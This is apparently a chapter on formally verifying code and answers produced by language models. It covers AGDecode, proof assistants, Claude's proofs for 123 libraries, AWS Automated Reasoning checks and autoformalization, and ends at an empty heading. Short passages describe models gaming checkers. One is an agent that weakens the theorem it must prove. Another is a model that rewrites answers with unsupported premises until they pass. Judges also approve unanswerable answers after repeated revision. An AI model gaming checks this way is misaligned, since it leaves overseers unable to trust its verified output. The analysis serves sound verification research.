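Ordinary types describe what kind of value a variable holds, but not which value, so a function that divides by `interval` is well typed even if `interval` can be 0. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules about values while a model writes C, a language common in medical devices and other embedded systems. The rules cover dividing by zero, reading a variable before the program has set it, and following a null pointer, which points to no object. C does not define what happens after any of these faults, so the program may crash or continue with meaningless data.

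AGDecode represents the unwritten parts of the program as holes. Suppose the model in the illustration has written this much, where □ stands for everything still to come:

`int daily_total(int dose, int interval) { return dose * 24 / interval; □`

AGDecode translates the whole text, including the hole, into logical constraints. It then uses a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together, to check whether any way of filling the hole would satisfy the rules. Nothing can fill the hole here, because `interval` may be 0 and the division runs before any code the model could add. AGDecode therefore does not let the model write this division. If the function had started with `if (interval <= 0) return 0;`, the solver would have found a valid completion and generation would have continued.

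Maghera and colleagues show the same effect in one of their test programs, which began with `assert(arr)` to stop the program if the array pointer `arr` is null. With that line in place, the model could generate code that reads from the array. When they deleted it, AGDecode blocked the opening bracket of `arr[`.

The solver can also return "unknown", because no procedure can settle every question of this kind and, in practice, solvers often run out of time first. Maghera and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. In conservative mode, AGDecode blocks the token, which keeps the checker sound but may block good code. In speculative mode, it allows the token and leaves the question to a later check. That check covers the entire text up to that point, so if it succeeds, it also clears the tokens that AGDecode let through unchecked.

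The table shows results for CodeLlama 13B on 77 programming tasks, with a limit of five seconds per check. The ranges cover three settings of the model's randomness.

| Solver's answer | Share of checks | Median time | Conservative mode | Speculative mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid completion exists | 31–39% | 1.1–2.0 s | allow | allow |
| No valid completion exists | 39–46% | 0.001–0.002 s | block | block |
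| Unknown (out of time) | 22–25% | 5 s | block | allow for now |

Maghera and colleagues ran only the speculative mode, and their prototype could not replace a token that a later check showed to be wrong. They do not report how many finished programs broke the rules. In a safety-critical system, a program whose final check ends in "unknown" has not passed and should go to the fallback.

How long a check takes depends more on which part of the code is unfinished than on the length of the program. After `arr[i`, the index could become `i + 1`, `i * 2` or any expression that starts with `i`, and the solver has to consider them all. Once the statement is complete, the check is usually easy, so Maghera and colleagues suggest checking at the end of each statement instead of after each token. They also left out a full model of memory to save time, so AGDecode can't show, for example, that a program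 never reads past the end of an array.

### Proving what a function computes

A function can be free of all three faults and still return the wrong number. To rule that out, we have to state what the right number is, which we can do with the preconditions and postconditions from the last section. For ordinary code, we can prove before running it that the postcondition will hold, which we can't do for a call to a language model.

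The function that counts doses could have this specification, where all values are whole numbers and n is the result:

Precondition: dose ≥ 1 and limit ≥ 0
Postcondition: n × dose ≤ limit and (n + 1) × dose > limit

The first half of the postcondition requires that n doses fit within the limit, and the second half that one more would not. Suppose the model writes this code, which subtracts one dose at a time from the amount that remains, r:

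```
n = 0
r = limit
while r >= dose:
    r = r - dose
    n = n + 1
return n
```

For a dose of 1000 mg and a limit of 4000 mg it returns 4. To prove it correct for all inputs, we need a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after every round:

n × dose + r = limit and r ≥ 0

At the start, n is 0 and r equals the limit, so the invariant holds. Each round adds one dose to the first term and subtracts one dose from r, so the sum doesn't change. r can't become negative, because a round only begins if r is at least one dose. The loop must end, since r shrinks by at least 1 each time. When it does, r is smaller than one dose. So n × dose = limit − r, which is at most the limit, and (n + 1) × dose = limit − r + dose, which is more than the limit, as the postcondition requires.

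The function needs this precondition because if the dose were 0, r would never shrink and the loop would run forever. Any code that calls the function must therefore ensure that the dose is positive.

Suppose someone leaves out the second half of the postcondition. The remaining half, n × dose ≤ limit, forbids an overdose, but a function that consists only of `return 0` satisfies it for every input. A proof that this function meets the postcondition would be valid, even though the patient would get no paracetamol.

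### Who checks the proof

Tools can do much of this work. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the programmer writes the conditions next to the code and a solver tries to prove them. For the loop above, one of the statements it has to prove is that a round preserves the invariant:

if n × dose + r = limit and r ≥ dose, then (n + 1) × dose + (r − dose) = limit and r − dose ≥ 0

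Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that programmers often still have to supply the invariant themselves, which takes knowledge of logic that most lack. It describes dafny-annotator, a tool that uses a language model to suggest annotations such as invariants. If the model suggests a false invariant, the solver can't prove it and the verification fails.

This approach requires trust in the solver, which is a large and complicated program. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq require less trust, because a small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof. As with certifying algorithms, it doesn't matter how the proof was found. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

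Kernels can have bugs too. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels, written in different programming languages, that can check the same proofs as the original. If two kernels give different results on the same proof, at least one has a bug.

The main obstacle to proving code correct used to be the work of writing the proofs. The correctness proofs for the C compiler CompCert are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's article. Language models can now write proofs on that scale, leaving people to specify what the proofs should establish.

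### Astrogator: a specification the user can read

In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) present Astrogator, a system for users who can't read the generated code. Astrogator works with Ansible, a language for configuring servers. An Ansible program, called a playbook, lists commands to install software, create users, copy files and so on. A central machine, called the controller, sends these commands to remote machines.

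Ordinary requests for such commands are often ambiguous. Councilman and colleagues asked six language models to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b", meaning that both paths were on the remote machine. All six instead wrote code that copied the file from the controller to the remote machine.

Astrogator puts a formal query between the user's request and the generated code. The query looks like English but has only one meaning. For example, `copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup` specifies both the source and destination machines. The user reads the query and confirms that it expresses what they want. Councilman and colleagues envisage a language model writing the query, but they did not build or test this step.

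The verifier then translates both the query and the playbook into a simpler language that describes changes to a machine's state, such as which files exist and who owns them. It works through the playbook symbolically, without running it on a real machine, and compares the resulting changes with those the query specifies. A knowledge base supplies details that the user may not know. For example, if the user writes "numpy", a Python library, the knowledge base supplies the Debian package name, `python3-numpy`.

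Tests could easily miss some of the errors that Councilman and colleagues found in generated playbooks. One task was to set a variable by replacing its line in a settings file. Some playbooks searched for lines beginning with the variable's name, `key`, instead of `key=`, so they could also overwrite a different variable called `keys`. A test on a machine without such a variable would have passed.

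Even a confirmed query doesn't settle everything. Let U be the set of programs that the user would accept, and S the set of programs that satisfy the query. A query normally leaves some details open, so

U ⊆ S

The verifier can prove that a program satisfies the query, but only the user can decide whether the program is acceptable. For instance, if a playbook installs extra software that the query didn't mention, some users will accept this and others won't. Astrogator can list such additions and assumptions for the user to approve, but Councilman and colleagues skipped this step in their evaluation and accepted any program that satisfied the query.

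On 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. The missing 8% matter more for safety. Suppose that 30% of generated playbooks are wrong and that the verifier accepts all the wrong ones it fails to identify. Then the share of accepted playbooks that are wrong would be

0.30 × 0.08 / (0.30 × 0.08 + 0.70 × 0.83) ≈ 0.04

That is much better than 30%, but 4% is far too high for most safety functions.

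The same design might suit drug orders. In the illustration, the clinician could confirm the line "paracetamol 1000 mg by mouth every 6 hours, at most 4000 mg in 24 hours", and a short program could then check the record against it exactly. The remaining risk would be that the clinician confirms the line without reading it.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

For decades, engineers proved programs correct only in exceptional cases. A well-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 or so lines of C took experts years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far larger project with the company Theorem, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) notes that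 the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to make it crash.

A fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes an input and passes it to the library. Claude's proofs cover 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In simplified form, each theorem states that

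for every input x under 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on x

This excludes crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs of that size, so a fuzzer could only try a tiny fraction of them.

The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that Anthropic's project automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, so people did not have to write a new one for each library. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The proofs are too long for people to read, but they don't have to because Rocq checks them.

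Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in the libexpat library, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for the buffer.

The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes, so unlike proofs about source code, they don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. The guarantee covers only the listed entry points, so an application that uses a library in some other way may still crash it. It also relies on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor family much less common than x86, which most servers and PCs use. A compiler produces different instructions for x86, and these need their own proof.

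*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library built into it.

A proof also covers only the property it states. A decompression library proved never to crash could still return the wrong text every time. For one program, the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, Claude proved the stronger property that it conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the format. Most software has no such description. If the hospital's ordering program were proved only not to crash, it could still swap the dose and the daily maximum.

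### When the model or the specification is wrong

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about these methods but isn't much reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the objection precise in *The proof is in the spec*. A checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms, but not that the definitions match the real program or that the theorem is what anyone needed.

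The function that counts doses can illustrate the first problem. Instead of subtracting, the model might have written a loop that continues while (n + 1) × dose ≤ limit. This version is also correct if integers are unbounded. But suppose it runs on a small processor whose integers wrap around to negative values after 32,767. If each dose is 10,000 units and the limit is 32,000, three doses fit. When the function tests a fourth, 4 × 10,000 becomes −25,536, which is below the limit, so the loop continues and the function allows too many doses. A proof that assumed unbounded integers would not reveal this error, but an attempt to prove the compiled code correct would fail and expose it.

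The gap between a program and its formal model grows when a language model writes both the formal model and the proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal specification of how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original paper on the method, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Specifications written by leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program.

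Translation by fixed rules is more reliable. If a rule is wrong, engineers can correct it once for all programs. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used existing tools to convert cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, and AI systems then wrote the proofs. With less effort, engineers can run the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results, which catches some differences but can't prove that there are none.

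Some software always remains outside the proof. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, fuzzed a version of zlib that had been verified in Lean and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes proofs about both the design and the code of a blockchain. Proofs about the design found faults in it, but could miss places where the code departed from it. A proof about the C++ code exposed undefined behaviour that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

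The second problem is a specification that doesn't express what people want. The postcondition that `return 0` satisfies is one example, and a precondition can fail in a similar way. Suppose that someone means to require that at least two doses fit within the limit, but leaves in an old condition that contradicts it:

dose ≥ 1 and dose > limit and limit ≥ 2 × dose

No numbers satisfy all three conditions, so every postcondition is provable, including that the answer is always 7. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent trained to get proofs accepted has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved instead of finding the bug. They also cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Some of these specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Language models used as judges missed a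 quarter of the failures.

People can review the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into the definitions and statements, which people checked over dozens of rounds. Reviewing a complete cryptographic protocol this way can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand, especially once Claude laid out the English and Lean versions side by side. Like any other checker, the reviewer should be independent of the model that wrote the specification.

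Engineers can also test a specification before they prove anything, by trying it on outputs that they already know to be right or wrong. For a dose of 1000 mg and a limit of 4000 mg, the two postconditions for the counting function give these results:

| Output n | Correct? | n × dose ≤ limit | Full postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | accepts | rejects |
| 3 | no | accepts | rejects |
| 4 | yes | accepts | accepts |
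| 5 | no | rejects | rejects |

A single wrong example, n = 0, exposes the weak version. A solver can test a precondition by searching for an input that satisfies it, and it would find none for the contradictory conditions above. But such tests only catch mistakes that someone thinks to look for. Even the full postcondition ignores any paracetamol the patient has already taken that day, and all four examples in the table would pass without revealing this omission.

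## Checking written answers against rules expressed in logic

A solver can reason directly about code but not about prose. Formalization is one way to check a written answer, such as "you may take another dose", against a written guideline. A language model translates both into logic, and a solver then tests whether the answer follows from the guideline.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells such a checker, called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works and how often it fails. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues released an earlier version of the paper under the same title in 2025.

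### Turning a policy into rules

The first stage runs once for each policy. A program splits the policy document into passages, and a language model translates each passage into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. Every variable has a type (true or false, a number, or one of a fixed list of options) and a description in English. If a rule has a syntax error, the model gets the error message and tries again. The program then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing, so that two passages about the admission fee use the same variable.

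Suppose the hospital in the illustration has this invented guideline: "Adults may take up to 4000 mg of paracetamol a day, or up to 2000 mg if they have severe liver disease." The resulting policy model, M, could contain three rules, where ⇒ means "if … then" and ⇔ means "exactly when":

severe_liver_disease ⇒ limit_mg = 2000
¬severe_liver_disease ⇒ limit_mg = 4000
allowed ⇔ daily_mg ≤ limit_mg

People can review these rules before any answer depends on them, and the effort is worthwhile because the same rules apply to thousands of answers. The service flags unused variables and contradictory rules. Fixed templates turn each rule into an English "if … then …" sentence, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust a language model's paraphrase. The solver can also generate test cases, each with a verdict that provably follows from the rules, so if a reviewer disagrees with a verdict, the fault must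 be in the rules.

Reviewing everything is realistic only for short policies. When An and colleagues ran the first stage on a 274-page document, it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

### Testing an answer

In the second stage, language models translate each claim in an answer into premises P and a conclusion C, using the policy's variables. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor's funds are at least 50 and the conclusion that the park allows entry.

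The solver then compares P and C with M. In the table, M ∧ P ⊨ C means that C is true whenever the rules and the premises are all true. The sample answers refer to the invented guideline.

| Verdict | Condition | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | "With severe liver disease and a limit of 4000 mg, you may take 1 g every 6 hours." |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | "With severe liver disease, you may take 1 g every 6 hours." |
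| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | "Without severe liver disease, you may take 1 g every 6 hours." |
| Satisfiable | neither C nor ¬C follows | "You may take 1 g every 6 hours." |

The solver tests for Valid by looking for a case in which M and P are true but C is false. C follows if it finds none. Otherwise, the service returns the case as a counterexample. For the last answer in the table, that would be a patient with severe liver disease.

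Contradictory premises make every conclusion provable, as the contradictory precondition did in the last section, so the service has to test for Impossible first. A solver that tested only for Valid would approve the dangerous dose in the first answer.

None of this helps if the translation is wrong, so three language models translate each answer separately. Each claim gets a confidence score:

confidence(P, C) = (number of translations that imply P ⇒ C and do not contradict P) / 3

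By default, a claim gets one of the four verdicts only if its score is 3/3. If two models translate an answer as "entry allowed" and the third as "entry not allowed", the two readings score 2/3 and 1/3, and the service reports an ambiguous translation. The formulas don't have to look alike, since the solver compares what they imply. The clause about contradicting P is needed because a translation in which P is false would imply P ⇒ C for any C. Comparing the translations catches occasional errors, but not a misreading that all three models share.

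### A plausible answer that does not follow

An and colleagues demonstrate the service with a park's pricing policy. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, and anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the admission with credits, which are worth $1 each but cost $0.60 and come in packs of five. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense".

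A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit in the low season. The chatbot answers that it isn't.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| After the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of credits | – | $9.00 |
| Remaining cash payment | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
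| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor can get in by buying 15 credits, with six cents to spare. The service therefore returned Satisfiable, with one case in which the visitor gets in and one in which they don't. An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the same answer, and both classified it as valid. Both models identified the credits but rejected them because of the lower discount, without calculating the total.

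The result also depends on what "final expense" means. In the table, the tax applies to what the visitor spends. If it applied to the full admission of $38.125, the total with credits would be about $35.94, and "not enough" would be correct. The solver's arithmetic is reliable, but someone still has to decide which meaning the park intended.

### What the 99% measures

AWS has advertised the service confidently from the start. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), it promised "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), it claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and it repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

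An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs based on 59 policy documents. Of the answers, 377 were correct and 186 should not pass, mostly because they had removed a necessary condition or reversed the answer. An and colleagues acknowledge that such edits may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice. Nobody reviewed the rules for this test. The service checked each pair three times, giving 1,689 decisions.

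| | Marked Valid | Not marked Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 548 |

These counts give very different impressions depending on which ones we divide:

soundness, as the paper defines it = 1 − 10 / 1689 ≈ 99.4%
share of Valid verdicts that were wrong = 10 / (169 + 10) ≈ 5.6%
recall = 169 / (169 + 962) ≈ 14.9%

Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. The checker isn't sound in the usual sense, which requires that it never accept a wrong answer. The paper defines soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are false acceptances, and it counts the 1,510 answers that the service did not approve among those decisions. By this measure, a checker that rejected every answer would score 100%.

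The score also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If only one answer in 200 were wrong, a checker that accepted everything would score 99.5%. Accuracy normally means the share of decisions that are right, and on that measure the service scored 42.4%, while accepting every answer in the test would have scored 67.0%.

An and colleagues chose this measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of requests a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that the measure rewards a checker for abstaining, so they also report recall. The measure makes sense for a company estimating its total exposure. But a nurse who sees "Valid" next to an answer about a dose needs to know how often a "Valid" verdict is wrong, which in this test was about one time in 18.

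That rate would be lower for a better chatbot, because a third of the test answers were wrong. Suppose that only 5% were wrong and that the checker still accepted 1.8% of wrong answers and 14.9% of correct ones. The share of approvals that were wrong would be

0.05 × 0.018 / (0.05 × 0.018 + 0.95 × 0.149) ≈ 0.006

A Valid verdict would then reduce the chance of an error from 5% to about 0.6%. This is an improvement, but far from a proof that the answer is accurate, and the hospital would have to handle 85% of the correct answers some other way. The estimate is also rough because each item ran three times, so the 10 false acceptances may come from as few as four different answers.

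### Comparison with LINC and model-based judges

An earlier system, *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), used a language model to translate the premises and conclusion of a reasoning problem into first-order logic, which can express statements about "every" and "some". The theorem prover Prover9 then returned true, false or uncertain, and the system took a majority vote over ten attempts.

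On problems written by experts, LINC with GPT-4 was right in 93% of the cases where it answered true or false, compared with 81% when GPT-4 reasoned step by step in prose. But LINC found only 60% of the true and false conclusions, compared with 75% for step-by-step reasoning. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. GPT-4's translation into logic left out that Harry is a person, so Prover9 couldn't prove that he had gained knowledge and returned "uncertain".

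First-order logic explains this pattern, because removing a premise can never make a new conclusion provable. A translation that loses a fact therefore usually lowers recall without causing a false acceptance. But losing an exception makes a rule stronger, which can cause one. If the translation of the hospital guideline dropped the exception for liver disease, the solver would validly derive from the wrong rules that everyone may take 4000 mg a day.

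An and colleagues used their own benchmark to test LINC and several methods that use a language model as a judge. The judge model is given the policy and the answer and produces a judgment without a solver. In the table, the judges all use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and FACTS Grounding is a published set of judging prompts.

| Method | False acceptances | Soundness score | Valid verdicts that were wrong | Recall |
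|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Three judges, all agree | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% | 55.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole response | 274 | 83.8% | 21.7% | 87.6% |

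LINC made one false acceptance but gave no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions. Raza and Milic-Frayling, in *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, report near-perfect precision on a substantial share of cases in public reasoning benchmarks. In their method, the model also writes concrete examples of the problem, and the solver checks the translation against them.

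With one translation, Automated Reasoning checks performed about as well as three judges who all had to agree, so the solver alone gave no visible advantage on this benchmark. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 false acceptances, but also 148 of the 317 correct approvals.

The service compares even less favorably with a single judge that reasons at length, which approved 622 correct answers, nearly four times as many. The judge was wrong in 7.3% of its approvals and the service in 5.6%. But the service approved only 179 answers, so its true error rate among approvals could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%, and the data don't establish that its approvals are more reliable.

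People can check the solver's work because it returns the translated claim and the rules behind its verdict. An engineer can then confirm with a separate theorem prover that the claim follows from the rules. A judge's explanation, by contrast, can be as fluent and wrong as the ones about the park. The solver's output also lets engineers trace a false acceptance to a particular rule or translation and repair it, which matters in a safety-critical system.

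### What human review adds

In a smaller experiment, An and colleagues formalized the airline Ryanair's refund policy twice, once automatically and once with human review. They tested both versions on the same 62 statements and answers, of which 44 were correct.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 | 25.0% |
| Human review | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 | 45.5% |

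One fault the review uncovered was a missing exception. An early passage in the policy rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage allows them in special cases, such as when the airline denies someone boarding. The automatic translation made both into unconditional rules. For a passenger who couldn't board, M then implied both that a refund was due and that it wasn't, so the service returned Impossible for a correct answer. The service also cited the two conflicting rules, which showed the reviewer what to fix.

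Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but is unclear about whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim one, and no translation method can settle that. In Werner's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*, Cook, an Amazon vice president and a co-author of the paper, says the biggest challenges include correct formalization and getting groups of people to agree on what rules mean.

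The review took several hours and clearly improved recall, but the evidence on safety is much weaker. None of the 20 approvals was wrong, which by the same calculation as for clean test runs shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of approvals are wrong. The reviewers had also used about two-thirds of the test cases while revising the rules. If only about seven of the 20 approvals came from unseen cases, the bound rises to about 35%.

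### Revising answers until the checker accepts them

A checker that rejects most correct answers isn't useful on its own, so An and colleagues recommend sending its feedback to a language model, which rewrites the answer and submits it again. When they tried this with reviewed policies from six businesses, the share of Valid answers rose from 9% before any revision to 46% after three rounds.

Most of the gain came from answers that were initially Satisfiable. In the illustration, the checker would report that "you may take 1 g every 6 hours" fails for a patient with severe liver disease. The model could then write "you may take 1 g every 6 hours if you do not have severe liver disease", which is Valid and better advice. Within five rounds, 69% of Satisfiable answers and 83% of Invalid ones became Valid, but none of the Impossible ones did.

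Repeated attempts also give wrong answers more chances to pass. To measure this, An and colleagues reran their main benchmark with up to ten rounds of revision for each checker. The benchmark includes 14 questions that human annotators marked as unanswerable from the source text, so every approved answer to one of them is a false acceptance.

| Checker | Approved before revision | Approved after up to 10 rounds | Unanswerable questions with an approved answer |
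|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |
| Three judges | 23.8% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| One judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 42.0% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |
| FACTS Grounding, part by part | 38.7% | 100.0% | 14 of 14 |

This is the paper's best evidence for using a solver. After repeated revision, two of the judging methods had approved an answer to every unanswerable question, so they no longer worked as checkers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also wrote the revisions, which may have made it especially likely to approve them. The service approved an answer to only one of the 14 unanswerable questions, but with so few questions, its true approval rate could still be as high as about a third.

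An and colleagues also had the checkers grade each other's final answers, which is less informative. Their figures imply that the panel of three judges rejected about 43% of the revised answers that Automated Reasoning checks had approved. Automated Reasoning checks rejected nearly 90% of the answers that the panel had approved. Both reject most correct answers, so their disagreement doesn't show which was right.

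A model can also get a Valid verdict without improving the answer, because the solver tests whether C follows from P, not whether P is true. In the hospital example, the model could respond to the feedback by writing "since you do not have severe liver disease, you may take 1 g every 6 hours". If the translation treats the first half as a premise, the verdict is Valid, even if nobody has examined the patient's liver. A hospital would have to take such premises from the patient's record instead of the answer.

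The check covers only facts that the policy has variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may return Valid.

According to the same documentation, the service only reports its findings and never blocks an answer, so the developer has to program what happens next. An and colleagues report that each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. This delay is acceptable for a question about refunds but too long for many emergency decisions.

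AWS has since applied automated reasoning to actions as well as written answers. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a preview service that checks each tool call by an AI agent against approved rules and blocks any call that violates them. A language model still drafts the rules from company documents, and people review the drafts. But a tool call already has named fields, so checking it should not require translating prose while the agent is running.

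## Whether a formula means what the sentence means

A solver gives an exact answer about a formula, but in the methods of the last section, a language model wrote that formula. If the formula differs in meaning from the guideline, the solver proves the wrong thing, and its output does not reveal the error.

In the hospital illustration, the guideline allows adults 4000 mg of paracetamol a day, or 2000 mg if they have severe liver disease. A model asked to turn this into a condition on each order could write any of these formulas:

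too strong: daily_mg ≤ 2000
faithful: daily_mg ≤ 4000 ∧ (severe_liver_disease ⇒ daily_mg ≤ 2000)
too weak: daily_mg ≤ 4000

The weak formula lets a dangerous order through for a patient with liver disease, while the strong one only sends more ordinary orders to the pharmacist.

When a program relies on a rule instead of enforcing it, the risk is a formula that is stricter than the rule. Suppose a stock program calculates how much paracetamol a ward could need, assuming that all orders obey the guideline. It can safely assume that each patient receives at most 4000 mg per day. If it assumed 2000 mg, the ward could run out. So a formula to enforce has to be sufficient, meaning that every order it permits obeys the guideline, and a formula to rely on has to be necessary, meaning that every order that obeys the guideline satisfies it. Neither has to match the guideline exactly.

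Even a faithful formula depends on what people take its symbols to mean. The solver treats `severe_liver_disease` as a name that can be true or false, and nothing in the formula connects it to a patient's liver. A theorem prover can compare the formula with another formula, but not with an English sentence. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) also note in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that one sentence can have several defensible formulas with different symbols. For example, a formula for "Every student passed some exam" can represent each exam as a separate object, or it can use a single property, "passed some exam". Both are correct, but only the first makes it possible to express later which exam a student passed.

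### Ordering candidate formulas by strength

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, try to make sure that any remaining error is on the harmless side. In their method, Entailment Graphs, a language model writes several candidate formulas and a solver orders them by strength. Their main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", which leaves open what counts as authentication. A model might propose these five readings:

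| Candidate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| TLS + token | every request uses mutual TLS, in which client and server show each other certificates, and carries a signed token that authorizes payments |
| TLS + address | every request uses mutual TLS and comes from an approved network address |
| TLS | every request uses mutual TLS |
| Credential | every request carries some valid credential, such as a key, token or certificate |
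| Credential on arrival | every request that actually reaches the service carries a valid credential |

Each candidate is a formula. For example, TLS is ∀r. P(r) ⇒ mtls(r), or "for every r, if r is a request to the payment service, then r uses mutual TLS". Given that a certificate counts as a credential, the solver can prove that

TLS + token ⇒ TLS ⇒ Credential ⇒ Credential on arrival
TLS + address ⇒ TLS

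The solver can't determine which candidate fits the English rule, because that depends on background facts about the service, which are also mostly in English. A language model therefore judges the fit, but it answers only narrow questions, each about the difference between two neighbouring candidates.

One search starts from the strongest candidates and moves down to find the weakest that is still sufficient. Suppose that u is sufficient and v is weaker. Everything that v permits is either something u already permits or one of the extra cases in v ∧ ¬u. So v is sufficient exactly when the extra cases also obey the rule:

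(v ∧ ¬u) ∧ context ⊨ rule

Unlike TLS + token, TLS allows services where every request uses mutual TLS but at least one has no token. If the judge decides that such services still obey the rule, the search moves down to TLS. Otherwise it stays at TLS + token.

The other search starts from the weakest candidates and moves up to find the strongest one that the rule guarantees. If v is necessary and u is stronger, then u is necessary too exactly when the rule guarantees whatever u adds:

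rule ∧ context ⊨ (v ⇒ u)

Call the results φ↓ (sufficient) and φ↑ (necessary). If a search returns several candidates, φ↓ joins them with "or" and φ↑ joins them with "and". A service that satisfies φ↓ obeys the rule, and a service that violates φ↑ breaks it. The cases in between are ambiguous, and a formula describes them:

φ↑ ∧ ¬φ↓ ∧ context

Acar and Goldweber work through three contexts with the same candidates.

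| Context | Weakest sufficient | Strongest necessary | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments on an open network | TLS + token | TLS + token | nothing |
| Trusted internal network | Credential | Credential on arrival | whether the rule applies before any request arrives |
| Regulated service that needs two independent layers | TLS + token, or TLS + address | TLS | whether some other second layer would do |

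On the open network, no list of approved addresses covers all legitimate customers, so the solver rules out TLS + address. The card industry's security standard requires proof that a request is authorized to make payments, so the judge keeps the token. This context settles what the rule means, and both searches end at the same formula.

On the internal network, the ambiguous cases are services where every request so far has carried a credential, but nothing enforces this. One example is a new service that has no credential check and isn't connected to the network yet. With the formula, the engineer can ask the rule's author a precise question.

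The result for the regulated service looks wrong. A token and an approved address are also two independent layers, so the rule doesn't guarantee mutual TLS. The judge should have rejected the step up from Credential. A customer could be relying on mutual TLS that isn't there.

### The theorem and its premise

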